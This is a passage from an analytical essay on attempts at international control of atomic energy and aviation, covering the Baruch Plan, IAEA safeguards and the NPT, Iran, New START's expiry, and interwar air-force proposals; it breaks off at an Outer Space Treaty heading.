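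Physicists tended to give shorter estimates. Leo Szilard said perhaps six years in October 1945, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said five, or 1951. Vannevar Bush and James Conant were closer in September 1944, when they advised that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Others became more relaxed as the Soviet test approached. In April 1948 Oppenheimer wrote that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", which he later admitted was a bad guess. In September 1948, eleven months before the test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest.

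Gordin observes that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer wait for a Soviet bomb. Bush and Conant are exceptions, but the pattern fits Groves. He knew that the Americans and their partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He was right that uranium and industry would be obstacles, and they slowed the Soviet project more than physics did. But he underestimated how much Stalin could force out of a ruined economy, and he seems to have ignored what he knew about Soviet spies.

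Many of the forecasts were also too vague to correct. People said "five years" in 1945 and again in 1948, so the expected date kept getting later. They rarely specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that most American policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead and expected to keep the monopoly or a comfortable lead for that long. They therefore did not much fear an arms race, and some thought the bomb gave them leverage in the meantime. They also overestimated their arsenal. In one plan from January 1946, military planners assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

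The forecasts probably made Americans less willing to bargain, but it is hard to say by how much. Groves already opposed giving up the bomb, and a long forecast helped his case. Bush had one of the shortest forecasts and still wanted control to come in stages. He worried that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets stronger, because the United States was sending its troops home while the Soviet Union kept its large armies.

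### Which explanations hold up

Much of the argument in 1946 was about the veto. Wallace and the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann thought it irrelevant, because if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they chose, including by war. The Canadian delegate, General McNaughton, warned the Commission that using force against a great power meant war whether or not that power had cast a veto. Baruch never had a good answer to this. Without the veto, the same war might have been fought in the UN's name.

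Shils and Wu think Baruch's rigidity wasted chances to find out what the Soviet government would accept. For example, Soviet delegates agreed that the control body could take some decisions by majority vote, but the Americans did not explore which ones. Even so, dropping Baruch's demand on the veto would probably not have produced a treaty. In 1947 Gromyko's heaviest attacks were on foreign management of Soviet plants, and the two sides still disagreed about inspection and the timing of disarmament.

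Stalin's decision to build a bomb is a much stronger explanation. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. Gromyko had a reason to spread the blame, but his account is supported by the cables of 1946, where Stalin and Molotov discuss inspection largely as a gap in their public position.

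In 1948 Shils suggested instead that Soviet leaders obstructed control partly because they did not grasp what the bomb could do. He noted that Stalin had seemed indifferent when Truman mentioned a new weapon at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. But the Soviet Union began a crash programme to build a bomb the following month, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Another of Shils's suggestions, that Moscow was stalling in the hope of getting its own bomb, has held up better.

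The United States was also reluctant to give up its lead, and this would have been a serious problem if the Soviet government had been more willing. The United States had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946, and its planners increasingly relied on the bomb to make up the difference. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed that summer, forbade sharing industrial atomic information with other countries until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed. Even if Baruch had offered a firm date for ending production, Congress could have overturned it.

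In January 1948, Oppenheimer, who had helped to write the original plan, acknowledged in *International Control of Atomic Energy* that Americans would give up their military advantage "only reluctantly" and really wanted the world to trust them as sole owners of the bomb. He thought other governments would have had trouble reconciling the plan with their own security and customs. The talks never got close enough to an agreement for those difficulties to become serious.

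Secrecy was an obstacle that neither side could easily have removed. Soviet leaders regarded their closed borders as a military defence and, according to Shils, also feared what their own citizens might learn from foreigners. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have reassured Washington without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence. That problem would have remained with a different Soviet leader or a more flexible American negotiator. American secrecy affected public opinion at home more than it affected the talks.

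Baruch was 75 and refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. Truman chose him largely because Congress trusted him, and later regretted the choice. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to go on serving under him. Baruch had wanted to negotiate disarmament in all weapons until Secretary of State Byrnes stopped him, and Wu suggests that his insistence on punishment may have been partly compensation for this. Gromyko had no such freedom to improvise, and he sometimes put off simple questions, apparently because he was waiting for orders from Moscow. But Baruch resigned after the vote of December 1946, and the deadlock continued for almost three years after that, so his temperament cannot explain much of it.

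### Could control have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would not have changed the result. They doubt that clearer thinking or better information in Washington would have been enough. They list changes that might have been: Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, a Soviet Union content with junior status, less conflict over Europe and Asia, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders far more worried about an arms race. They also list a successful American strike on the Soviet programme, which would have imposed control by force rather than by agreement.

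Their judgement is persuasive for the Baruch Plan, because Stalin's bomb programme and Soviet secrecy would each probably have been enough to prevent agreement. It is less persuasive for the years before 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and the most important uncertainty is how Stalin would have responded to an earlier offer.

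Looking back, Oppenheimer mainly blamed Soviet non-cooperation, but he also thought Americans had been so busy working out their own policy that they had hardly tried to influence the Soviet leaders in person. He wanted talks between heads of state. Instead, the American government took the matter to the UN, where delegates could discuss high policy only clumsily. Meanwhile, its conduct in other disputes with Moscow undermined the confidence it was asking for on atomic energy.

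The strongest case that international control could have worked is for the early approach that Bohr urged, made before July 1945. Neither side had a bomb then, so each government would have been giving up only the prospect of one, and the question of who moved first would have been much easier to settle. The leaders were also still meeting in person. Oppenheimer thought that announcing a finished weapon after hiding the work from an ally might have cast doubt on American willingness to cooperate. Telling the Soviets earlier would have avoided that, and their spies were already passing on much of what they would have been told.

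An approach to the Soviet Union in 1944 or early 1945 would probably have improved the chances of some agreement, but it would hardly have made international ownership of the world's atomic industry more likely. A smaller Soviet bomb project already existed, and Stalin would still have had to admit foreign inspectors. Oppenheimer concluded that events gave "little support" to the view that prompter and more generous action would have worked, although he added that only a historian with access to Soviet decisions could answer the question. The Soviet documents published since give no reason to be more hopeful.

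A more modest agreement was more likely than the Baruch Plan. Oppenheimer considered a ban on atomic weapons with lighter inspection, and conceded that the United States might have tried for one when relations with the Soviet Union were better. By 1948 he saw no hope in it. The official American position was that such limited agreements would increase suspicion and rivalry. They would also have deprived the United States of the advantages of its head start.

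## What atomic energy got instead: inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After 1949 governments gave up on international ownership of atomic energy and slowly built a weaker system, in which nations would run their own nuclear industries and international inspectors would check that nuclear material did not go into bombs.

The French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt advised his country's delegation in the UN talks of the 1940s and later chaired the IAEA's board. His 1986 article *A forerunner of the NPT?* argues that the Soviet proposal of June 1947 closely resembled the system that governments eventually adopted. The proposed control commission could only have recommended action to governments and the Security Council. Goldschmidt thinks that if everyone had accepted such a treaty by 1948, when only the United States had bombs, the arms race might have been much slower. That seems optimistic,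 because by his own account the first Soviet reactor had started up on Christmas Eve 1946, and the British government secretly decided to make its own bombs a few weeks later.

Goldschmidt also noticed an early case of unequal rules. The peace treaties that the victors of the Second World War signed in February 1947 barred Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Romania from having atomic weapons but left the victors free to have them. The later system combined this inequality with the inspections Moscow had proposed.

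### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a new international agency. Governments with nuclear stockpiles would give it some of their uranium and bomb material, which it would store and supply for electricity, medicine and farming. Contributions could begin without an agreement on worldwide inspection, the issue on which the earlier talks had broken down. Eisenhower noted in his diary that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still come out relatively stronger.

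The Soviet government at first wanted a ban on weapons before it would discuss an agency, then dropped the condition. The IAEA began work in July 1957. It never became the large fuel bank proposed in the speech, because supplier countries preferred to sell or give reactors and fuel directly. Its second task, checking that material meant for peaceful use stayed in peaceful use, became the important one. In the early years it inspected only what a government volunteered or a supplier insisted on, so a country could have one reactor under inspection and another that inspectors never entered.

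Atoms for Peace also spread nuclear knowledge that would later worry inspectors. The United States gave research reactors and training to dozens of countries. One of those reactors started up in Tehran in 1967.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland first proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The American and Soviet governments wrote most of the final text, which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose argument Hatz summarises, argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping further spread. The timing is consistent with this, but the treaty was also much easier for them to accept than the Baruch Plan, since neither had to give up a weapon or open a military plant to inspection. The Soviet government particularly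 wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and agreement came quickly once the United States dropped its plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet.

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. The other parties agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, the countries that have this technology promise to help them, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to hold disarmament talks. France and China did not join until 1992. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. It now has 191 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary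 events threaten its supreme interests.

| | The five recognised nuclear states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace speech, 1953 | Level 0: one government's proposal | Level 0 |
| IAEA, from 1957 | Level 1: inspection only of what they volunteer | Level 3 for plants and material under IAEA inspection, level 0 for the rest |
| NPT, from 1970 | Level 2: binding promises not to spread weapons and to negotiate disarmament, with no inspectorate to check them | Level 3 for all their nuclear material |

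The right to peaceful technology covers even the most sensitive plants, which enrich uranium or reprocess spent reactor fuel to extract its plutonium. A government can legally build either kind if it declares the plant and lets inspectors in. The American consultants of 1946 had rejected this arrangement because inspectors cannot check intentions.

### How safeguards work

The IAEA calls its system of checks "safeguards." A government first declares its nuclear material and plants and gives the IAEA the design of each plant. Inspectors then visit to confirm that the buildings match the designs and that the initial stock of material was declared correctly.

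Next comes accounting, which works much as it does in a warehouse. The operator divides the plant into areas, measures everything that enters or leaves each one, and about once a year stops work to measure what is there. The accountants then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material measured at a plant almost never matches the plant's records exactly, even when none has been diverted, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to pipes and filters.

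Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again. An inspector who has checked a container closes it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving traces, and cameras watch places such as spent fuel pools. When inspectors return, they compare the operator's books with the government's reports, count items, take radiation readings and send samples to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. They come more often where the material could be made into a weapon more quickly. The IAEA aims to check separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium every month, spent fuel every three months, and low-enriched uranium once a year.

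If the IAEA finds a discrepancy, it can ask for a special inspection at other sites. If the government refuses, the IAEA's 35-member board can report the refusal to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

### Why accounting cannot rule out a diversion

The reprocessing plant Japan has been building at Rokkasho is designed to separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb, so at full capacity the plant would separate enough for a thousand bombs annually. The IAEA expects the measurements at this kind of plant to have a combined standard error of about 1 per cent, which here is 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. Even with no theft, the yearly plutonium balance, which should be zero, would be off by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three.

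Inspectors need to keep false alarms rare. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when nothing is taken, they have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg (1.645 times the standard deviation of 80 kg). If someone takes 8 kg during the year, the average shortfall rises from zero to 8 kg, and the chance of an alarm rises from 5 per cent to about 6. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing, the thief would have to take about 263 kg (3.29 standard deviations), enough for more than thirty bombs.

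Better measurement reduces the problem but does not solve it. To detect the loss of 8 kg on the same terms, the standard error would have to fall to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the plutonium handled. Calculating the balance every month helps against a sudden theft, since each balance then covers only 667 kg and inspectors could expect to detect a loss of about 22 kg. It helps much less against a thief who takes two thirds of a kilogram a month. A badly calibrated instrument also errs in the same direction every month, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

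Real plants have lost track of far more than 8 kg. At the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed chamber. The leak went on for about eight months until a discrepancy in the material accounts led staff to find it in April 2005. Nobody had stolen any plutonium, but a theft could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

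At large plants the IAEA therefore relies heavily on cameras, seals, monitors on the pipes and inspectors who are there whenever the plant runs. With these, the agency can confirm that no material left the building by a known route, which it cannot do from the accounts alone. This is close to the permanent, expert and rather dreary inspection that the consultants of 1946 thought no international body could sustain. The system has coped partly because very few countries outside the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states reprocess fuel on a large scale.

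### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

These checks cover only plants and material that a government has declared. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991 the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in other buildings on the same site. This confirmed the objection delegates had made in 1947, that visits to declared plants would miss a hidden one.

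In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can sign. A state that joins must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit other locations at 24 hours' notice and take swabs that can reveal microscopic traces of enriched uranium. This helps them check whether the state's declaration is complete, rather than only whether the declared material is all there.

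The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have one in force. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt do not, and Iran applied it for two periods without ratifying it.

### The nuclear states that never appeared

Forecasts that nuclear weapons would spread quickly have a poor record too. In a televised debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy cited indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. There were then four nuclear states, and China became the fifth in October 1964. In March 1963, as president, Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. Israel probably had a bomb by 1970 and India tested a device in 1974, so there were at most seven nuclear states in 1975. Today there are nine: the five recognised states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

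Kennedy's 1963 warning was conditional, because he added "unless we are successful". He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and American policy over the next decade aimed to prevent what he had warned of. His 1960 version gave a date without that condition, and it was wrong.

Other forecasters made the same mistake. In *Predicting Proliferation* (Brookings Institution, 2009), Moeed Yusuf reviewed six decades of such predictions and found that nuclear weapons had consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected. Forecasters tended to count the countries that could build a bomb and assume that many of them would. By 1986 Goldschmidt could point to national nuclear power programmes in some two dozen countries, so the capacity did spread roughly as people feared, but most of those governments did not want the weapon enough to build it. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled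 them around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

In 1945 and 1946, many people saw a choice between effective international control and catastrophe, but neither followed. A partial system, at level 3 for most countries and level 2 for the most dangerous ones, coincided with the slow spread of nuclear weapons and no nuclear war. It is hard to say whether this system caused the slow spread, because two other forces were also at work.

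### Suppliers and allies

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States. In response, the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. Since 1992 its members have agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to non-nuclear states that accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The group has 48 members, decides by consensus and has no treaty, so formally it is at level 1. The rules work because each member writes them into its own export law, which makes breaking them a crime.

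Supplier controls slow a programme and raise its price, but they cannot stop a determined government for ever. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan bought or copied centrifuge parts from European firms in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also broke its own rule in 2008, at American urging, by allowing nuclear sales to India.

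American alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia, if necessary with nuclear weapons, and several of those countries could have built their own. The United States also used pressure. South Korea began a secret weapons effort in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country. American officials then warned that this put the whole relationship at risk, and South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant. Taiwan stopped under similar pressure.

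The treaty let these governments renounce the bomb publicly and see that their neighbours had done the same, but for South Korea the alliance with the United States probably mattered more. Security guarantees are not always enough either, since Britain and France were American allies and built bombs anyway. Sweden had no such guarantee and gave up its programme in the 1960s.

### North Korea and Iran

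North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. An agreement with the United States froze its reactor from 1994 to 2002, then collapsed. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* describes its nuclear force today as small but viable. Safeguards detected the cheating early in this case, but enforcement failed because no government was prepared to go to war and sanctions did not change the leadership's mind.

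Iran's case is more serious for the inspectors because they can no longer monitor its nuclear program. Iran hid an enrichment plant until 2002. In 2015 it accepted strict limits in a deal with six powers, but it began to exceed them after the United States left the deal in 2018. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American bombers joined later.

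Since then Iran has kept inspectors out of every site the two countries bombed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). The IAEA cannot verify what became of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of the bomb isotope, uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so the stock could yield about ten after a little more enrichment. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not been able to for well over a year.

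Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attack. IAEA inspectors were due there on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. By November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The Iranian government says it will resume full safeguards once conditions permit and the threats of attack stop. At the IAEA's board on 19 November, Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). In the same month, members of the Iranian parliament debated leaving the NPT (Euronews, 2026, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*).

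Iran had hidden nuclear work in the past and enriched uranium far beyond any civilian need, so its complaint about the attacks does not refute the charge against it. But other governments will notice that inspections did not protect a plant from bombing, and some may conclude that declaring a plant mainly helps an enemy target it.

### The Review Conference of 2026

The parties meet every five years or so to review the treaty. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. The last draft included a statement that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on keeping the statement, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks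 on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward because he saw that there was no consensus.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks NPT review conferences should stop concentrating on regional disputes, since a single dispute deadlocked each of the last three. The 2015 dispute was over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 dispute was over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear states for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament.

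The successive drafts support the second complaint. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals, no first use of nuclear weapons and a successor to the last American-Russian treaty. The American delegate said afterwards that his government would have joined consensus on what was left. Agreement in May would have produced a thin document. The failure to agree changed no country's legal obligations, but it damaged the bargain between the nuclear states and the rest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear states it was wrong to assume that other countries would keep their promise while the five neglected theirs. The next conference is in 2031.

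### The largest arsenals without limits

The leading states accepted their strictest rules outside the NPT, in treaties between Washington and Moscow that began in 1972. Under the 1991 START treaty and its successor, New START, each side inspected the other's bases. These treaties are at level 2 on the control scale because no international body took part, although the two governments checked compliance far more closely than level 2 suggests.

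New START, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was the first treaty that let inspectors count the warheads on a missile (Liang and Kimball 2026, *New START on the Brink*). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2023 Russia formally suspended inspections and data exchange in protest at American support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The State Department judged in January 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but not on a large scale.

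The New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time since the early 1970s (*After New START*, 2026). President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but the American government never formally replied. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia says it will respect the limits for as long as the United States does. President Donald Trump wants a new treaty that also covers China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks but*, 2026). In February, China's disarmament ambassador again said that the two larger powers must cut first.

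On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), though Xi Jinping did not repeat the demand that the other two cut their arsenals first. The three leading nuclear states are now at level 1 on the size of their arsenals.

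## Aircraft and space: proposals for international ownership and what came of them

The American consultants who proposed international ownership of atomic energy in 1946 were reviving an idea that others had already suggested for aircraft. Between the wars, politicians and campaigners, mostly British and French, drew up plans for a world airline and an international air force. Governments rejected these plans but later accepted joint ownership or licensing for communications satellites and the deep seabed, which mattered much less to their security.

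### The fear of the bomber

After the First World War, British writers on air power such as Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves argued that the next war would open with a "knock-out blow", in which thousands of bombers would attack cities, civilians would lose the will to fight, and their government would surrender within days or weeks. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2010) finds that this fear was strongest in Britain, which German aircraft had already bombed.

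Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader and a senior minister, told the House of Commons on 10 November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". People usually quote the line as an expression of despair, but in the same speech, reproduced on the history site Airminded (2007), Baldwin said the world's air forces ought to be abolished if possible. Because any government could turn airliners into bombers, he also wanted the countries with air forces to study whether they could control civil aviation. He admitted that "nobody knows quite what it means" when people speak of international control.

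In 1934 Philip Noel Baker, a scholar of international relations, proposed a League of Nations air force of about a thousand fighters, which would replace Europe's national air forces. He estimated that it would cost £20 million a year, a fifth of what European governments were spending on their own air forces. Its commander would come from a small country and its bases would be in small countries, so that no powerful government could seize them. The consultants of 1946 addressed the same problem in a similar way, by proposing to spread atomic plants among many countries.

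A committee whose secretary was the journalist Jonathan Griffin designed a corporation called World Airways, which would own every civil aircraft and aerodrome in the world. No country could supply more than 10 per cent of its staff. The public would buy shares at post offices, and because the corporation could not insure against war losses, shareholders everywhere would have a reason to want peace.

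An international air police force had support in every major British party. Labour promised one in its 1935 manifesto, and in 1936 Winston Churchill became president of the British section of the New Commonwealth, a society that campaigned for one. J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, objected that no country would let the League of Nations decide questions of war and peace, so Europe would have to federate first. The pacifist Helena Swanwick thought the threat of League bombing might lead an aggressor to strike first.

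### Geneva, 1932 to 1935

The French war minister, André Tardieu, opened the World Disarmament Conference in February 1932 with a plan to internationalise civil aviation and give the League a police force. He probably did not expect it to succeed. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* cites Foreign Ministry documents that support a contemporary's charge that the plan's makers "did not mean to disarm at all".

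The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) proposed that only international "Air Transport Unions" could own transport aircraft above a certain weight. Countries would keep their smaller aircraft. Governments would sit on the Unions' assemblies and councils, international companies would fly the routes, and member states would share out the orders for new aircraft. The League could requisition the whole fleet against an aggressor. The French left the weight limit blank, although it would have determined how much of aviation the Unions owned.

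Each leading state had a reason to hold back. The Treaty of Versailles had taken away Germany's air force, so the Germans gained from any rule that disarmed the others. In May 1932 the conference's Air Commission rejected, by 22 votes to 7, a German resolution that would have marked all military aviation for abolition or internationalisation, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932). *Regulation of Aviation*, a press report of February 1933, records the American delegate saying that control of civil aviation was neither feasible nor desirable for his country, given its geography. Baldwin told Parliament a few weeks later that control must not hamper the development of aviation (Hansard, 1933). British members of Parliament had also protested against any suggestion of abolishing the Royal Air Force. The Spectator's *War in the Air* (1932) called their protest hard to understand,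 since London was so exposed to the French air force.

The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933), which the British submitted in March, would have banned bombing "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". The exception suited Britain, which used its air force to keep order in Iraq and on the north-west frontier of India. Six powers, including Britain, France and the United States, would have been allowed to keep 500 military aircraft each. A permanent commission would have worked out how to abolish the military aircraft that remained, but only if it could find an effective way to supervise civil aviation.

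Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933 and announced in March 1935 that it had an air force again. That June the British minister Anthony Eden told Parliament that pressing for more talks on the air plan would serve no useful purpose (Hansard, 1935).

Aldous Huxley judged the prospects of an international air force correctly in 1937, when he called it inconceivable that the French and Germans, or the Americans and Japanese, would man one together. Even its campaigners had mostly made proposals and warnings rather than forecasts. They also wrongly assumed that bombers could deliver a knock-out blow, forcing a quick surrender by attacking cities. The war showed that aircraft mattered enormously, but that bombing cities did not have this effect. Had governments created the force to prevent such a blow, they would have given up sovereignty to avert something that bombers of the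 1930s could not do.

### The jointly owned airline of 1944

Australia and New Zealand revived the ownership plan during the war, for civil aircraft only. The *Australian - New Zealand Agreement* (1944), signed that January, called for an International Air Transport Authority that would own and fly all the aircraft on the main international routes. Each country would keep its domestic services and could still build aircraft. If the plan failed, the two governments would support state-owned routes within the British Commonwealth.

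By September 1944 the Australian government knew that the United States and the Soviet Union opposed the plan for international ownership, and apparently China did too (DFAT's *Commonwealth Government to Fraser*, 1944). It still took the proposal to the civil aviation conference that opened in Chicago on 1 November, which 54 nations attended and the Soviet Union did not. According to the Australian delegate's report to Canberra (Drakeford, *Drakeford to Forde*, 1944), the conference passed a Brazilian amendment that accepted international ownership as an objective but called it premature. Only Afghanistan and, to general surprise, France supported the original proposal. France then asked the conference to consider trying the idea on a single route, but the chairman ruled this out of order.

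The Southland Times' *Control of Civil Aviation* (1944), a New Zealand editorial from the day before, gave the best explanation. Allied officials had met at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, that autumn to plan the UN, and had kept the principle of national sovereignty. The editorial argued that governments that would not give up control of their armed forces would not give up their airlines to an arm of the same organisation. The United States also had a commercial reason to keep control of its airlines, because it was about to finish the war with most of the world's long-range transport aircraft. Its delegation wanted a body with only consultative and technical functions, according to the Grey River Argus' *No Global Control* (1944).

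### What ICAO does

In December 1944 the conference produced the Chicago Convention, which starts from the opposite principle. Its first article, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) puts it, recognises that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. The convention set up ICAO, which now has 193 member states. It excludes military aircraft almost entirely.

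ICAO's members agree on standards for pilots' licences, airworthiness, air traffic control and other matters, and each government writes them into its own law. A government that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, so the standards bind only governments that do not opt out. Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) says that ICAO cannot close a country's airspace or shut down a route.

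For half a century ICAO did not systematically check whether governments did what they had agreed to. Members accepted safety audits in 1997, after accidents had been rising, and the programme began in 1999. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains how it works. Auditors ask up to 790 standard questions about a country's aviation law, its inspectors, its handling of accidents and so on. The score is

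effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country that satisfied the auditors on 500 of 700 applicable questions would score 71 per cent. The global average at the end of 2024 was 68.67 per cent, up about six points in ten years. Accident investigation scored lowest, at 56 per cent. Governments were better at passing laws than at acting on them, since the average for resolving known safety problems was 57 per cent.

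ICAO's auditors examine a government's supervision of aviation, whereas IAEA inspectors measure the nuclear material itself. Audits once followed a fixed cycle that gave every country equal attention. *A New Approach* (Donoghue 2010) identified this as a basic flaw. Since 2013 ICAO has chosen which countries to visit partly by risk. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 members, though governments had asked it to postpone ten activities in the previous three years.

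Fatal accidents have fallen considerably since 1999, even as traffic has grown. ICAO attributes this partly to the audits and partly to better technology and other safety measures. It compares the accident record with a projection from earlier accident rates, so it cannot separate these causes.

The real penalties come from other governments. The Chicago Convention lets a state reject another state's certificates if they fall short of the minimum standards. The United States can block new flights by airlines from a country with poor supervision, and the European Union publishes a list of banned airlines. Most governments want their airlines to fly abroad, so they have a commercial reason to comply.

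That incentive does little to prevent the use of force. In May 2025 ICAO's council ruled that Russia was responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia rejected the ruling and appealed to the International Court of Justice. Civil air safety is close to level 3 on the control scale, since there are international audits but states can opt out of the rules. ICAO's control over bombers, which caused the original fear, remains at level 0.

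### The air force in the UN Charter

The international air force came closest to existing in 1945. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2026) recounts that the Soviet delegation had raised the possibility of an international force at Dumbarton Oaks. The negotiators settled instead on national contingents that the Security Council could call on. Article 45 of the UN Charter therefore asks members to keep air force contingents "immediately available" for joint action. Under Article 43, each member would agree with the Council on the forces it would supply.

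No government has ever concluded an agreement to supply forces to the UN Security Council. The military chiefs of the five permanent members tried to set the terms in 1946 and 1947. The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute equal forces of each type. The United States, which had by far the strongest air force, wanted contributions that were comparable overall but different in kind. Even if they had agreed, the force could not have restrained any of the five, because each could veto its use.

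### Space after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. In January 1958 President Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet premier that both countries stop testing missiles in outer space and use it only for peaceful purposes. The Soviet government replied in March by proposing a ban on military uses of space and a UN agency to run joint research, on condition that the United States closed its foreign bases. Each side was again asking the other to give up its main advantage, since the Soviets were ahead in long-range rockets and the Americans had bombers stationed around the Soviet Union. The UN set up a committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, which still exists.

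President Kennedy made the most far-reaching proposal on 20 September 1963, when he asked the UN General Assembly why a flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition and suggested a joint American and Soviet expedition. The Soviet government gave no official answer. Congress forbade spending on a joint landing without its consent. Kennedy nevertheless told NASA in November to prepare proposals for cooperation, ten days before he was killed. Khrushchev's son later said that his father had been coming round to the idea, but Khrushchev lost power in October 1964. A joint expedition would have required the two countries to show each other their rockets, which were closely related to their missiles.

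### The Outer Space Treaty

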